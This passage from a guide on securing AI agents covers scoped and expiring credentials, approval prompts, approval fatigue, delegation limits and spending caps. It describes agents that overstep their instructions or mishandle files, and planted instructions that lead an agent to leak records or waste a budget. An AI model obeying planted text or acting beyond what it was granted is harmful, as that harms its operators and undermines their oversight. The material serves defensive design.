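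Access can also shrink while the agent works. Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers every night and posts a short summary. It has ten minutes, and its template also lets it open a support case with the payment company. When the agent requests the confidential report, the system closes the agent's routes to the payment company before releasing the report. If the agent later follows a planted note in a ledger and tries to attach the account history to a support case, the attempt fails, even though the agent could open support cases at the start.

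This protects against a deceived agent without anyone having to watch it. Silverlock acknowledges that the protection can't stop a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through a route the system doesn't cover. He also considers the problem unsolved for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

The agencies and Cloudflare both want credentials that expire with the job, and both reserve human approval for unusual or consequential decisions. They differ over whether an agent should work with sensitive systems. Silverlock's example involves live financial records, which the agencies would presumably keep away from agents for now. Neither position supports standing access where task-bound access would do.

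### The wallet providers' case against approving every payment

Companies that sell wallets for agents argue that requiring approval for every payment defeats the purpose of having an agent. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched its agent wallets in February 2026, it complained of agents "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Coinbase has a commercial interest in agents that make their own payments.

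The argument is still good for small purchases. Suppose an agent buys data at five cents a request, and a person who earns $40 an hour takes 30 seconds to approve each purchase. Each approval costs about 33 cents, more than six times the price of the data. This only shows that people shouldn't approve each payment. Someone can still approve a budget and a list of sellers in advance, and Coinbase's own wallets let users cap spending per transaction and per session.

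### Do people read approval prompts?

One clear advantage of human approval is that a person may know things the software doesn't, such as that the group is in a dispute with a supplier. Supervision can also help an agent avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors and found that human supervision improved avoidance of the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. Participants often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, although some missed actions because they had to watch two panels at once.

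Most of the figures on everyday approval come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which is more informative, though someone may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

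Users also switch the prompts off more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study, says that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in a higher share. Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted more independence from the start and changed the setting once they knew the product.

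Frequent or unclear permission prompts are part of the reason users allow harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script permits everything in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

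Anthropic's August post also describes a controlled experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

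The decline fits approval fatigue, but even the fresh testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still missed 11%. He worries more about planted instructions than about accidents.

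People did much better in a smaller, independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Much of what they allowed was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% let through. They allowed only 32% of the other six actions. The out-of-bounds actions were probably easier to catch than a rare bad command among routine ones, because the descriptions were in plain language and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds.

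Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so the lighter load didn't make them more careful. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them under those rules, and blocked only about 40% overall. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a fully randomized one. Still, it suggests that an operator who fills a grant with "ask first" rules shouldn't expect the later decisions to be careful.

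Evidence from real work is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues followed 400 reviewers, who approved 27.9% of agents' code changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was justified.

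### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The review would take 100 minutes a day, so a ten-minute job like the dataset agent's would take nearly two hours. If software sent only the riskiest 5% to the reviewer, there would be ten actions to check, which would take five minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for something similar, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to people.

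In 30 days the agent takes 6,000 actions. If one in 1,000 is harmful, that makes six. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the software sends to the reviewer, and d the share of those that the reviewer stops. The number that get through is

6 × (1 − s × d).

When the reviewer sees everything, s is 1. In the table, 13.6% is the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment, 60% is close to Yan's result, and 90% represents a very attentive reviewer. The sorting rate of 83% comes from Anthropic's tests, and random selection would achieve 5%.

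| Reviewer stops | All 200 reviewed | 10 reviewed, sorting finds 83% | 10 reviewed, sorting finds 50% | 10 reviewed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

In every row, selective review lets more harm through. It prevents more harm than full review only if the reviewer becomes much more careful with the shorter list. If the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops rises from 13.6% with the long list to 90% with the short one, the number that get through falls from 5.2 to 1.5. There is little evidence for such a large improvement. If the reviewer stops 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, selective review would let about 5.2 through, the same number as full review at 13.6%, and save 95 minutes a day.

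The sorting rate is uncertain as well. Anthropic tested its classifier on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. Often it identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. It flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A more cautious first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would send the reviewer about 17 actions a day instead of ten.

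Human reviewers may disagree about which actions to flag. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model judge 125 agent actions as three different reviewers. It judged 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Turan also simulated a human reviewer who tires after 25 actions. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. That result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

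An operator could instead let the software block whatever it flags. Anthropic has made this sort of arrangement the default for many of its users, but still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. With a miss rate of 17%, the software would let through about one harmful action a month and wrongly block about 24 harmless ones. The limits on what the agent can lose or damage therefore have to hold without a reviewer.

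### The decision for the dataset agent

The research group's records are public or licensed and contain no personal data, so the agencies' advice allows an agent to do this job. The group could then decide as follows.

| Resource | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administration of the cloud account | No access | The agent could create accounts and keys that outlast the task |
| Writing to the dataset's storage area | Task-bound, for each daily run | The task has a clear end, and backups outside the agent's reach make errors reversible |
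| Publishing a new version | Task-bound, with a one-day delay before release | Nobody can recall a version that others have downloaded |
| Rented compute | Task-bound, one machine of a fixed size that shuts down automatically | The agent needs it for only ten minutes a day |
| Key to the paid data source | Standing, limited to downloads and held by a broker | The data company issues no short-lived keys |
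| The $600 monthly budget | No card or wallet; a cap on what the two suppliers may charge | The agent doesn't need to choose sellers |

The key to the data source is the one standing credential left, and the group should accept it only if the data company blocks downloads beyond the paid allowance. If the company bills for the excess instead, nothing limits the loss, so a member of the group should start each download. The wallet providers' argument doesn't apply here because the agent buys from only two companies, and both can bill the group. It would apply if the agent had to buy small amounts of data from dozens of sellers.

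The delay before publication means that users get records a day old, but it gives a person time to act. The group could make its data manager responsible, with a deputy for holidays. Each day the data manager would see one summary with the number of records added, changed and removed, and any files that had never been public before. The data manager would make one decision a day instead of 200, and it would concern publication, the effect that is hardest to undo. People often miss errors that leave no visible sign, so the software should also automatically hold back any release that contains raw licensed records or removes an unusual number of entries.

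The group should also move the daily run from six in the morning to ten, when someone who can cancel the agent's access is at work. At six, the data manager would probably learn of a problem hours after the run had finished.

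## Issuing accounts and credentials

The research group's plan gives the dataset agent task-bound access to most resources and leaves one standing key with a broker. To carry out the plan, someone has to create an identity for the agent, choose what each credential permits and how long it lasts, store the secrets, tie each credential to its holder, and decide whether the agent may pass any access on. Each choice affects the next, so a credential that lasts ten minutes, for example, needs much less protection in storage than one that lasts a year.

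### An identity and a named owner

An agent can work under a person's login, a key it shares with other software, or an identity of its own. Using a person's login is the quickest to set up, and may be hard to avoid for a coding agent on someone's own laptop. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, compares using a person's login to sharing a password, because it obscures who acted. The post suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs they can reach.

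Separate identities are the better choice for agents that work unattended. If several agents share a key and one misbehaves, the logs don't show which one it was, and cancelling the key stops all of them. Separate identities avoid both problems, but they take longer to set up, and a shared key leaves the group with only one key to look after. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities.

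The group also has to decide what the identity refers to. *AI Identity* distinguishes between the model, the configured agent (a model with its instructions and tools) and the individual running process. Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model, so a service would learn very little from an identity for the model. An identity for the configured agent stays the same from day to day, which suits a grant. An identity for each process shows which of two simultaneous runs deleted a file. The dataset agent can have a lasting name and a new run number each morning.

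Each identity needs an owner who knows what it is for. A team can remain the owner through staff changes, but each member may assume that another is paying attention. A named person is easier to reach, but the agent loses its owner when that person leaves. The group could name its data manager as the owner and record the deputy as well. Booth and colleagues list a standard called SCIM, which lets software create, update and remove accounts across many systems. A large organisation could use it to suspend an agent's accounts when the owner leaves. A small group only needs a line in its checklist for departing staff.

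### One request, step by step

Most standards for agent credentials build on OAuth, which lets software use a service within limits and without the user's password. An *authorisation server* issues tokens to the software, and the service checks them.

Suppose the dataset agent reaches its storage area through a tool server, a program that offers agents a set of operations. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a widely used open standard for connecting agents to such servers, sets out how the agent gets permission. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

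1. The agent's software asks the tool server to write a file, without presenting a token. The server refuses. Its reply states which scope the operation needs and where to look up the authorisation server.
2. The software makes up a random secret. It sends a scrambled version of the secret to the authorisation server, along with the scope it wants and the address of the tool server.
3. The data manager logs in to the authorisation server through a browser and approves the request. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code.
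4. The software trades the code and the original secret for an *access token*. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
5. The software repeats its request with the access token. The tool server checks that the token hasn't expired, that the authorisation server issued it for this particular tool server, and that its scope covers writing. It then writes the file.

An access token usually expires soon after it is issued. The authorisation server may also issue a *refresh token*, which the software can exchange for a new access token without asking the data manager again. If the refresh token works for months, the agent has standing access, even though each access token lasts only ten minutes. An auditor who looks only at the access tokens would miss this longer access.

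The browser step suits an agent that works for a person who is present. For an unattended job, the agent can request a token in its own name, and the authorisation server checks its identity against limits that someone approved earlier. The dataset agent should work this way, because nobody needs to log in for an update the group has already approved.

### Choosing the scope

Many services offer only a key that gives access to everything in the account. An agent with such a key never stops because it lacks a permission, but, as NIST points out in its post, the operator can't set finer limits.

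OAuth scopes are usually short labels such as "files:write". They can separate reading from writing, but "files:write" could cover every file on the server. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension of OAuth, replaces the label with structured details. In step 2 of the trace, the software could list the action (add files) and the location (the dataset's folder) as separate fields. The group's credential then matches its grant much more closely, but only if the authorisation server and the storage service both support those fields. If either doesn't, a separate storage area with its own label has much the same effect.

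When a token's scope is too narrow, the tool server refuses the operation and identifies the missing scope. The software can then request a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, it requests the missing scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. Permissions can also accumulate this way. To prevent this, the operator can start each task from the original scope and set a maximum scope at the authorisation server.

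Software acting in its own name may also stop when it lacks a scope. The dataset agent should do this and report the failure. Its task is the same every day, so a sudden need for a new permission suggests that something has changed at the supplier or someone has misled the agent. A research assistant whose question changes every hour would need more flexibility.

The group shouldn't rely on the software's default either. If the server refuses access without specifying a scope, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the rules, this list is meant to cover only basic functions, but whoever built the server decides how long it is.

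### Choosing the lifetime

The main argument against credentials without an expiry date is that they require no attention, so they can keep working long after they leak. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), over 64% of the leaked secrets that worked in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but it tested these credentials directly. The company suggests that teams leave old secrets in place because replacing them could interrupt live systems.

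A token's lifetime can also be too short. If the dataset agent's ten-minute job receives a ten-minute token, a slow download can make the update fail halfway through. A 15-minute token leaves some margin and still cuts the group's exposure by a factor of 96, compared with 144 for a ten-minute token.

Refresh tokens are useful when a task has no predictable end. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may keep working long after the user has left, and that the July version of the Model Context Protocol explains how their software can request refresh tokens. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls for short-lived access tokens. It also requires authorisation servers to replace the refresh token after each use if the software can't keep a secret of its own, such as a program on a user's laptop. A stolen copy then stops working once the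 real software has used the token, but a thief who uses it first may still gain access.

The dataset agent doesn't need a refresh token. It can prove its identity on each run and get a new 15-minute token, as long as the proof doesn't depend on another long-lived secret.

### Where to keep the secret

The simplest place for a key is the agent's configuration file, and many setup guides recommend it. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in Model Context Protocol configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when the company checked. NHIMG, an industry group for non-human identities, cites only the larger number. The smaller number better measures immediate danger, but it may be too low because GitGuardian cannot automatically test some kinds of secret. Neither number measures the share of agents that leak their keys.

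The protocol's rules allow this problem because they apply OAuth only to tool servers that the agent reaches over the web. A tool server that runs on the same computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's software should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a stored key.

The same key is also often stored in several places. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 computers infected in the Shai-Hulud 2 malware attack and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. Deleting a key from one file may therefore leave several copies behind. An encrypted secret store reduces the number of copies, but the agent then needs a credential to open it.

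*Workload identity* solves this last problem by having the computer system certify the running program's identity. *AI Identity* describes how this works in SPIFFE, an open standard, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. When the dataset job starts, a SPIRE program on the same machine checks its properties, such as the user account it runs under and the exact version of its software package. If they match the properties that the operator registered, the job receives a short-lived certificate. It can present this certificate to the authorisation server to get the access token it needs for step 5. This avoids storing a reusable key in a file, and another program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it.

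The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth for its systems, so the method works at scale. Someone has to run the identity service and update the registered properties when the software changes, so a small group would probably do better to use its cloud provider's equivalent. Workload identity proves only which program is running. A planted instruction can mislead the agent without changing any property that SPIRE checks.

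### Key, token or broker

The paid data source accepts only a long-lived key, so workload identity can't replace the key. A broker can at least keep the key away from the agent. The table compares a brokered key with a key stored in the agent's files and with a short-lived token.

| | Key held by the agent | Short-lived token | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains from the agent's files | Everything the key permits, until someone cancels it | Everything the token permits until it expires, or longer if a refresh token is there too | No key; perhaps a pass for sending requests to the broker |
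| What a thief gains from the central service | There is none | The power to issue tokens | Every key in the broker |
| Extra delay | None | One exchange per token | One extra step per operation |
| Upkeep | Little at first; later, someone has to replace every copy | An authorisation server, and services that accept its tokens | A service that must run whenever the agent works, with a connection to each outside service |

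Delay is rarely a good reason to choose the key over a broker or a token. If each extra step took 50 milliseconds, a broker would add ten seconds to a run with 200 operations, and a token would add 50 milliseconds. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, measured the permission checks of a similar service on a laptop processor. 99% of them took 0.24 milliseconds or less, so almost all of the delay would come from the network.

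Upkeep is a more serious concern, because a broker that holds keys for twenty agents is a very attractive target, and all twenty stop working if it fails. A broker is worth the trouble for services that issue only long-lived keys, but short-lived tokens are usually simpler where a service accepts them. The operator should also make sure the broker checks who is making each request. *AI Identity* argues that someone who steals from an agent behind a broker gets nothing usable, but this is true only if the thief can't use the agent's pass from another computer.

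A broker doesn't stop a misled agent from misusing the operations it is allowed to perform, even if the agent never sees the key. If a planted comment leads the dataset agent to request the wrong records, the broker will download them, because the request is valid, comes from the right agent and is for a permitted operation.

Muruaga tested a gateway outside the model against 1,054 attacks from a public collection, assuming that the agent always obeyed the attacker. The gateway checked the kinds of action but not their details. It blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, because each needed a forbidden combination, such as reading a private file and then sending something out. Of the 510 attacks that did harm directly, 60.4% got through, each using a single action that the agent was allowed to take.

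A broker can prevent more of this if it also checks the details of a request, such as the recipient or the folder. For the paid source, it could allow downloads only from a list of the record collections the group uses. The agent could still download a permitted collection at the wrong time, but that would do little harm.

### Tying a credential to its holder

Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. They are simple to use, and nearly every service accepts them.

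Proof of possession makes a stolen access token useless by itself. In DPoP (RFC 9449), one version of this, the agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. In step 5, the software signs its request with the private key, and the tool server checks the signature as well as the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't sign a new request without the private key. *AI Identity* describes this as especially useful for agents, because their tokens often last longer than people's and pass through more systems.

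Proof of possession offers less protection if the thief takes over the agent's computer. The private key may be stored with the token, and even if special hardware protects the key, the thief can have the computer sign requests. Proof of possession could have hindered the Drift thief, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the thief couldn't reach. It also doesn't help when an agent is misled, because the agent signs the harmful requests itself.

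Tokens should also work at only one service. In the trace, the software included the tool server's address in its request for this reason. The protocol requires tool servers to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids them to forward the tokens they receive. Otherwise a malicious tool server could use an agent's token to enter the agent's other accounts. The address check needs no extra keys, so operators should require it even where a service doesn't support DPoP.

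### Passing access on

The safest rule is to forbid an agent from delegating at all, and the dataset agent can do its work under that rule. An agent that splits a large job among other agents needs a different rule. It could give them its own token, but they would then have all of its access, and the logs would show only one agent.

Token exchange is better. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how software can trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token makes it look as if the data manager were acting, while a delegation token identifies both the data manager and the agent. If the tool server in step 5 needs files from a second service, it can exchange its token for a delegation token, so that the second service can see who is acting for whom.

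However, recording the delegation chain doesn't limit the access passed along it. Muruaga points out that token exchange doesn't calculate how much to reduce access each time one agent passes a task to another. South and colleagues extended OAuth for agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), and Muruaga intends *Bounded Agents* to add further limits to such grants.

In Muruaga's system, a scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted kinds of action A, the permitted classes of data D and the forbidden combinations of actions X. Each agent receives the overlap of the sender's scope and the scope of its own role:

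S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The permissions can only shrink along the chain, while the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. Software outside the agents calculates the overlap. It also enforces six ceilings, which can stay the same or fall but never rise:

- the number of times access may pass from one agent to another
- the total potential damage
- the number of irreversible effects
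- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

For the damage ceiling, each resource has a score between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40%, the difficulty of reversing the effect for 40% and the sensitivity of the data for 20%. A shared team document scores

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40.

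An agent can use a resource only if its score fits within what remains of the ceiling after earlier actions in the chain. Muruaga suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop.

Suppose the data manager asks a coordinating agent to prepare an announcement. The coordinating agent passes the text to a writing agent, which passes it to a proofreading agent. The table uses Muruaga's sample scores and a starting ceiling of 1.

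| Holder | Scope of its role | Scope it receives | Damage ceiling | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data manager | | Database (0.88), outside email (0.78), shared document (0.40), calendar (0.14); read, write, send, delete | 1.00 | Any of the four |
| Coordinating agent | Email, document, calendar; read, write, send | Email, document, calendar; read, write, send | 0.70 | Document, calendar |
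| Writing agent | Database, document, calendar; read, write, delete | Document, calendar; read, write | 0.49 | Document, calendar |
| Proofreading agent | Email, document; read, send | Document; read | 0.34 | Nothing |

The writing agent can't use the database, although its role includes it, because the coordinating agent had no database access to pass on. The coordinating agent has email in its scope but can't send any, because email's score of 0.78 is above the agent's ceiling. The proofreading agent can't do its job at all, because the document it is allowed to read has a score above the agent's ceiling of 0.34. To let it work, the operator would have to start with a ceiling of about 1.17, multiply by 0.74 instead of 0.7, or have the coordinating agent call the proofreading agent directly.

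Earlier actions count too. If the coordinating agent adds a calendar entry before it delegates, it uses up 0.14. The writing agent then has only 0.35 left and loses the document as well. The default values are therefore cautious, but an operator should work through the actual chain before relying on them.

Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent before it in the chain. The proof assumes that permissions narrow at each hop, that each agent inherits the damage already counted, that every resource keeps the same score throughout, and that no attacker controls the software that enforces the rules. But reach may stay the same from hop to hop if the operator sets wide roles and doesn't lower the ceilings.

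A second proof, about forbidden combinations of actions, requires a complete list of them that doesn't change during the session and a system that checks actions one at a time. A complete list is hard to achieve. When Muruaga removed a single pair of actions from the list, the share of successful data thefts in the 544 cases rose from zero to 39.9%.

The system also keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends, so it can't detect a forbidden combination of actions spread over several days. This is probably the most important gap for an agent with lasting storage.

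The extra checks also hindered legitimate work. In live tests with one of Anthropic's models, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. Muruaga used only artificial test cases and has no results from real organisations. The overlap rule is still worth adopting, because even a simple system can refuse to give an agent more access than its sender had.

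### Where the standards stand

The main building blocks exist, but there is no complete standard for agent credentials. Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project in February 2026 with five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate access, logging what they do, and tracking the data they use. They limited it to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Comments closed on 2 April.

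In a later post that draws on those comments, NIST mostly warns against old habits such as shared credentials and permanent keys. It recommends OAuth and SPIFFE as starting points and announces another post on the principles of agent identity. Detailed instructions for building such a system were still being planned.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has several relevant drafts. One of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that the existing standards provide useful parts but no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. It is an individual proposal from April and lapses on 1 November 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it, so an operator shouldn't build a system that depends on its details.

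The Model Context Protocol has developed faster. Tabata counts six refinements to authorisation in the version of 28 July 2026. Two cover refresh tokens and the scopes that software should keep when it requests more. The others help software find the right authorisation server, check that a reply came from it, describe itself correctly when it registers, and avoid using one server's credentials at another. But authorisation is still optional under the protocol, so an operator has to check whether each tool server requires tokens.

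*AI Identity* surveyed the field in April and found five gaps that no current standard closes:

- Credentials can't prove that an agent is still pursuing its operator's purpose.
- After several delegations, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action.
- Someone can copy an agent together with its credentials, and several copies can then act as one.
- Organisations often can't see what their agents do, and strict rules may push staff towards unapproved agents.
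- Nobody knows what it would cost to verify very large numbers of agents.

The survey concludes that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, while Tabata and NIST put more trust in existing standards. This disagreement matters much more when agents from different companies pass tasks to one another than when an operator runs one agent without delegation, a case that OAuth and workload identity already cover fairly well. The second gap the survey identifies is a good reason to keep delegation chains between companies short and to have each company issue its own tokens.

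### The dataset agent's credentials

The group can now turn its earlier decisions into credentials. The data manager owns all of them, and the agent may not delegate any.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Where the secret is | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workload certificate | Proves which job is running; permits nothing else | 15 minutes | In the running job's memory | The registered version of the job |
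| Storage token | Read and write in the dataset's folder | 15 minutes, without a refresh token | In the running job's memory | The job, if the storage service supports DPoP; otherwise anyone with a copy |
| Publishing token | Submit one version for release the next day | 15 minutes, one use | In the running job's memory | Same as the storage token |
| Key to the paid source | Download the record collections the group uses | Standing; the agent's access to the broker ends with the run | In the broker | The broker, for requests from the agent's own job |
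| Key for starting machines | Start one machine of a fixed size each day | Standing | In the group's scheduling software | The scheduling software, never the agent |
| Cloud administrator's login | The whole account | Set by the cloud company | With the data manager and the deputy | People only |

The agent can't run until it has a machine, so the scheduling software starts one for it. The agent therefore never needs permission to rent a machine.

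Before the first live run, the data manager should test some operations that the table rules out. A test job could try to write outside the dataset's folder, use a token after 20 minutes, and contact the broker from another computer. If any attempt succeeds, the system allows more than the grant does, and the group should fix this before the agent starts work.

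## Setting a budget that holds

The research group's credentials limit what the dataset agent can do, but not how often. The broker will download a permitted collection of records as many times as the agent requests it, and the data company may charge for each download. The group therefore also needs a budget that the agent cannot exceed, even when it is mistaken or several copies of it spend at once.

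### Alerts, instructions and hard caps

Unlike a hard cap, an alert doesn't block the next payment. If the group has only an alert at $600 and a faulty run passes that amount on a Friday evening, the agent can keep spending until someone reads the message on Monday. An alert set below the cap is still useful because it gives someone a chance to find a fault before the cap stops the work.

A hard cap stops useful spending as well as waste. That does little harm if it only delays a dataset by a day. But for an agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running, an unpaid cloud bill could be worse than an overspend, so its operator might reasonably choose a high cap and an early alert.

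An instruction such as "never spend more than $600 a month" does not enforce a budget, because a planted comment can contradict it. The model can also miscount, or have no record of what another run has spent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, discusses defences that rank an operator's instructions above other text. These stop many planted instructions but work less well when the agent must reason about financial goals that interact with its limits. The survey recommends enforcing spending limits in the software that signs payments or holds the credential, and keeping that software separate from the model.

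*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, puts the spending rules and the signing key together in one isolated program. The program reads the amount and the recipient from the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's description. It also keeps its record of past spending where the agent can't write, because an agent that could edit the record could restore its budget by erasing past spending. The protection fails if the agent can reach the signing function by another route.

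### Which limits to set

Each kind of limit stops a different kind of loss, so most agents that spend money need several.

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $20 | A single large mistake | Many small purchases, or a large one split into parts |
| Per period | $600 a month | Further spending once the month's money is gone | The whole $600 in an hour, and again next month |
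| By payee | Two named suppliers | Payments to strangers | Useless purchases from those two suppliers |
| By rate | 30 payments an hour | A loop that buys the same thing thousands of times | Steady waste at a lower rate |
| Total | $3,600 for a six-month project | Monthly spending that continues long after the project | Any loss smaller than the total |

AESP combines several of these limits in eight checks. Before signing a payment, the software checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain and the type of operation. It also checks whether the agent has paid successfully under this policy before, how much money would remain, and whether the payment fits the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A person has to review any payment that fails a check.

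None of the eight checks limits the number of payments per hour. Wang acknowledges that an attacker could queue payments for the moment the permitted hours begin and spend the day's budget within seconds. The protocol's sample policy allows 100 units per payment and 500 a day, so five payments would use up the budget. With a limit of one payment an hour, the fifth would come four hours after the first, and someone might notice before the budget was gone.

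Operators could also misread AESP's limits in two ways. The protocol counts each currency separately, so an agent that may spend 500 a day in each of three dollar-linked currencies can spend 1,500 a day. When an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so a generous policy written for emergencies also applies on ordinary days unless the operator restricts when the agent can use it.

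Wang has tested the software's functions but has not yet published results on how well the checks stop unauthorised payments. The planned experiment has 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones. The target is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests automatically while blocking or escalating at most 5% of the legitimate ones. The checks could catch about 95% of the unauthorised requests at best, because about 50 of them would pass every check individually and are suspicious only as a sequence.

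### The largest possible loss

An operator can work out the largest possible loss before giving an agent any money. Let p be the limit per payment, r the number of payments the agent can make per hour, and t the number of hours until someone stops it. The agent can make at most r × t payments of at most p each. If C is the amount left under the cap for the current period, it can't spend more than C either. The loss L is therefore at most the smaller of the two:

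L ≤ min(C, p × r × t).

Suppose an agent may spend $20 per payment and make 30 payments an hour, and nobody stops it for 48 hours over a weekend. The second term is

20 × 30 × 48 = $28,800.

A $20 limit on each payment, with no cap on total spending over a period, permits a loss of 48 times the group's monthly budget. A $600 monthly cap reduces the largest loss to $600, or to $1,200 if a new month begins during the weekend, because the agent can then spend $600 from each month. A rolling cap, which counts the previous 30 days, would keep the loss to $600 in both cases.

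This agent could reach its $600 monthly cap in one hour by making 30 payments of $20. Stopping it within ten minutes would limit the loss to $100, but stopping it after two hours would save nothing. A daily cap would reduce the loss more than a slightly faster response. A cap of $20 a day would limit the weekend's loss to $60, since 48 hours can include parts of three calendar days.

The formula covers only payments made under these limits. An agent can delete files or publish confidential records without paying anything. A $5 purchase might commit the group to a year's subscription, or come with a credential that gives the agent new powers. If a service bills at the end of the month, the agent can run up a debt before any payment counts against the cap.

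Separate limits on spending and on each type of action can reduce some of these losses. An operator might allow an agent $500, 20 changes to a live system and 100 paid requests, without letting it trade unused dollars for more changes. However, limiting the number of actions doesn't limit the damage each one does, since a single message can disclose an entire customer list.

### When several agents spend at once

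Suppose five sub-agents share a budget of $100. Each one reads the balance, sees $100, confirms that its $60 purchase fits, and pays. Every check was correct when the sub-agent made it, but the five have spent $300 in total. If each sub-agent then records the balance it calculated, the ledger shows $40 left, and anyone who looks only at it will think the sub-agents have spent $60.

The same thing can happen without AI. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a payment-control design from the identity company ChainIT, warns that two simultaneous requests can together exceed a limit if both read the same balance. Agents make this more likely because they can start sub-agents and send many requests within seconds.

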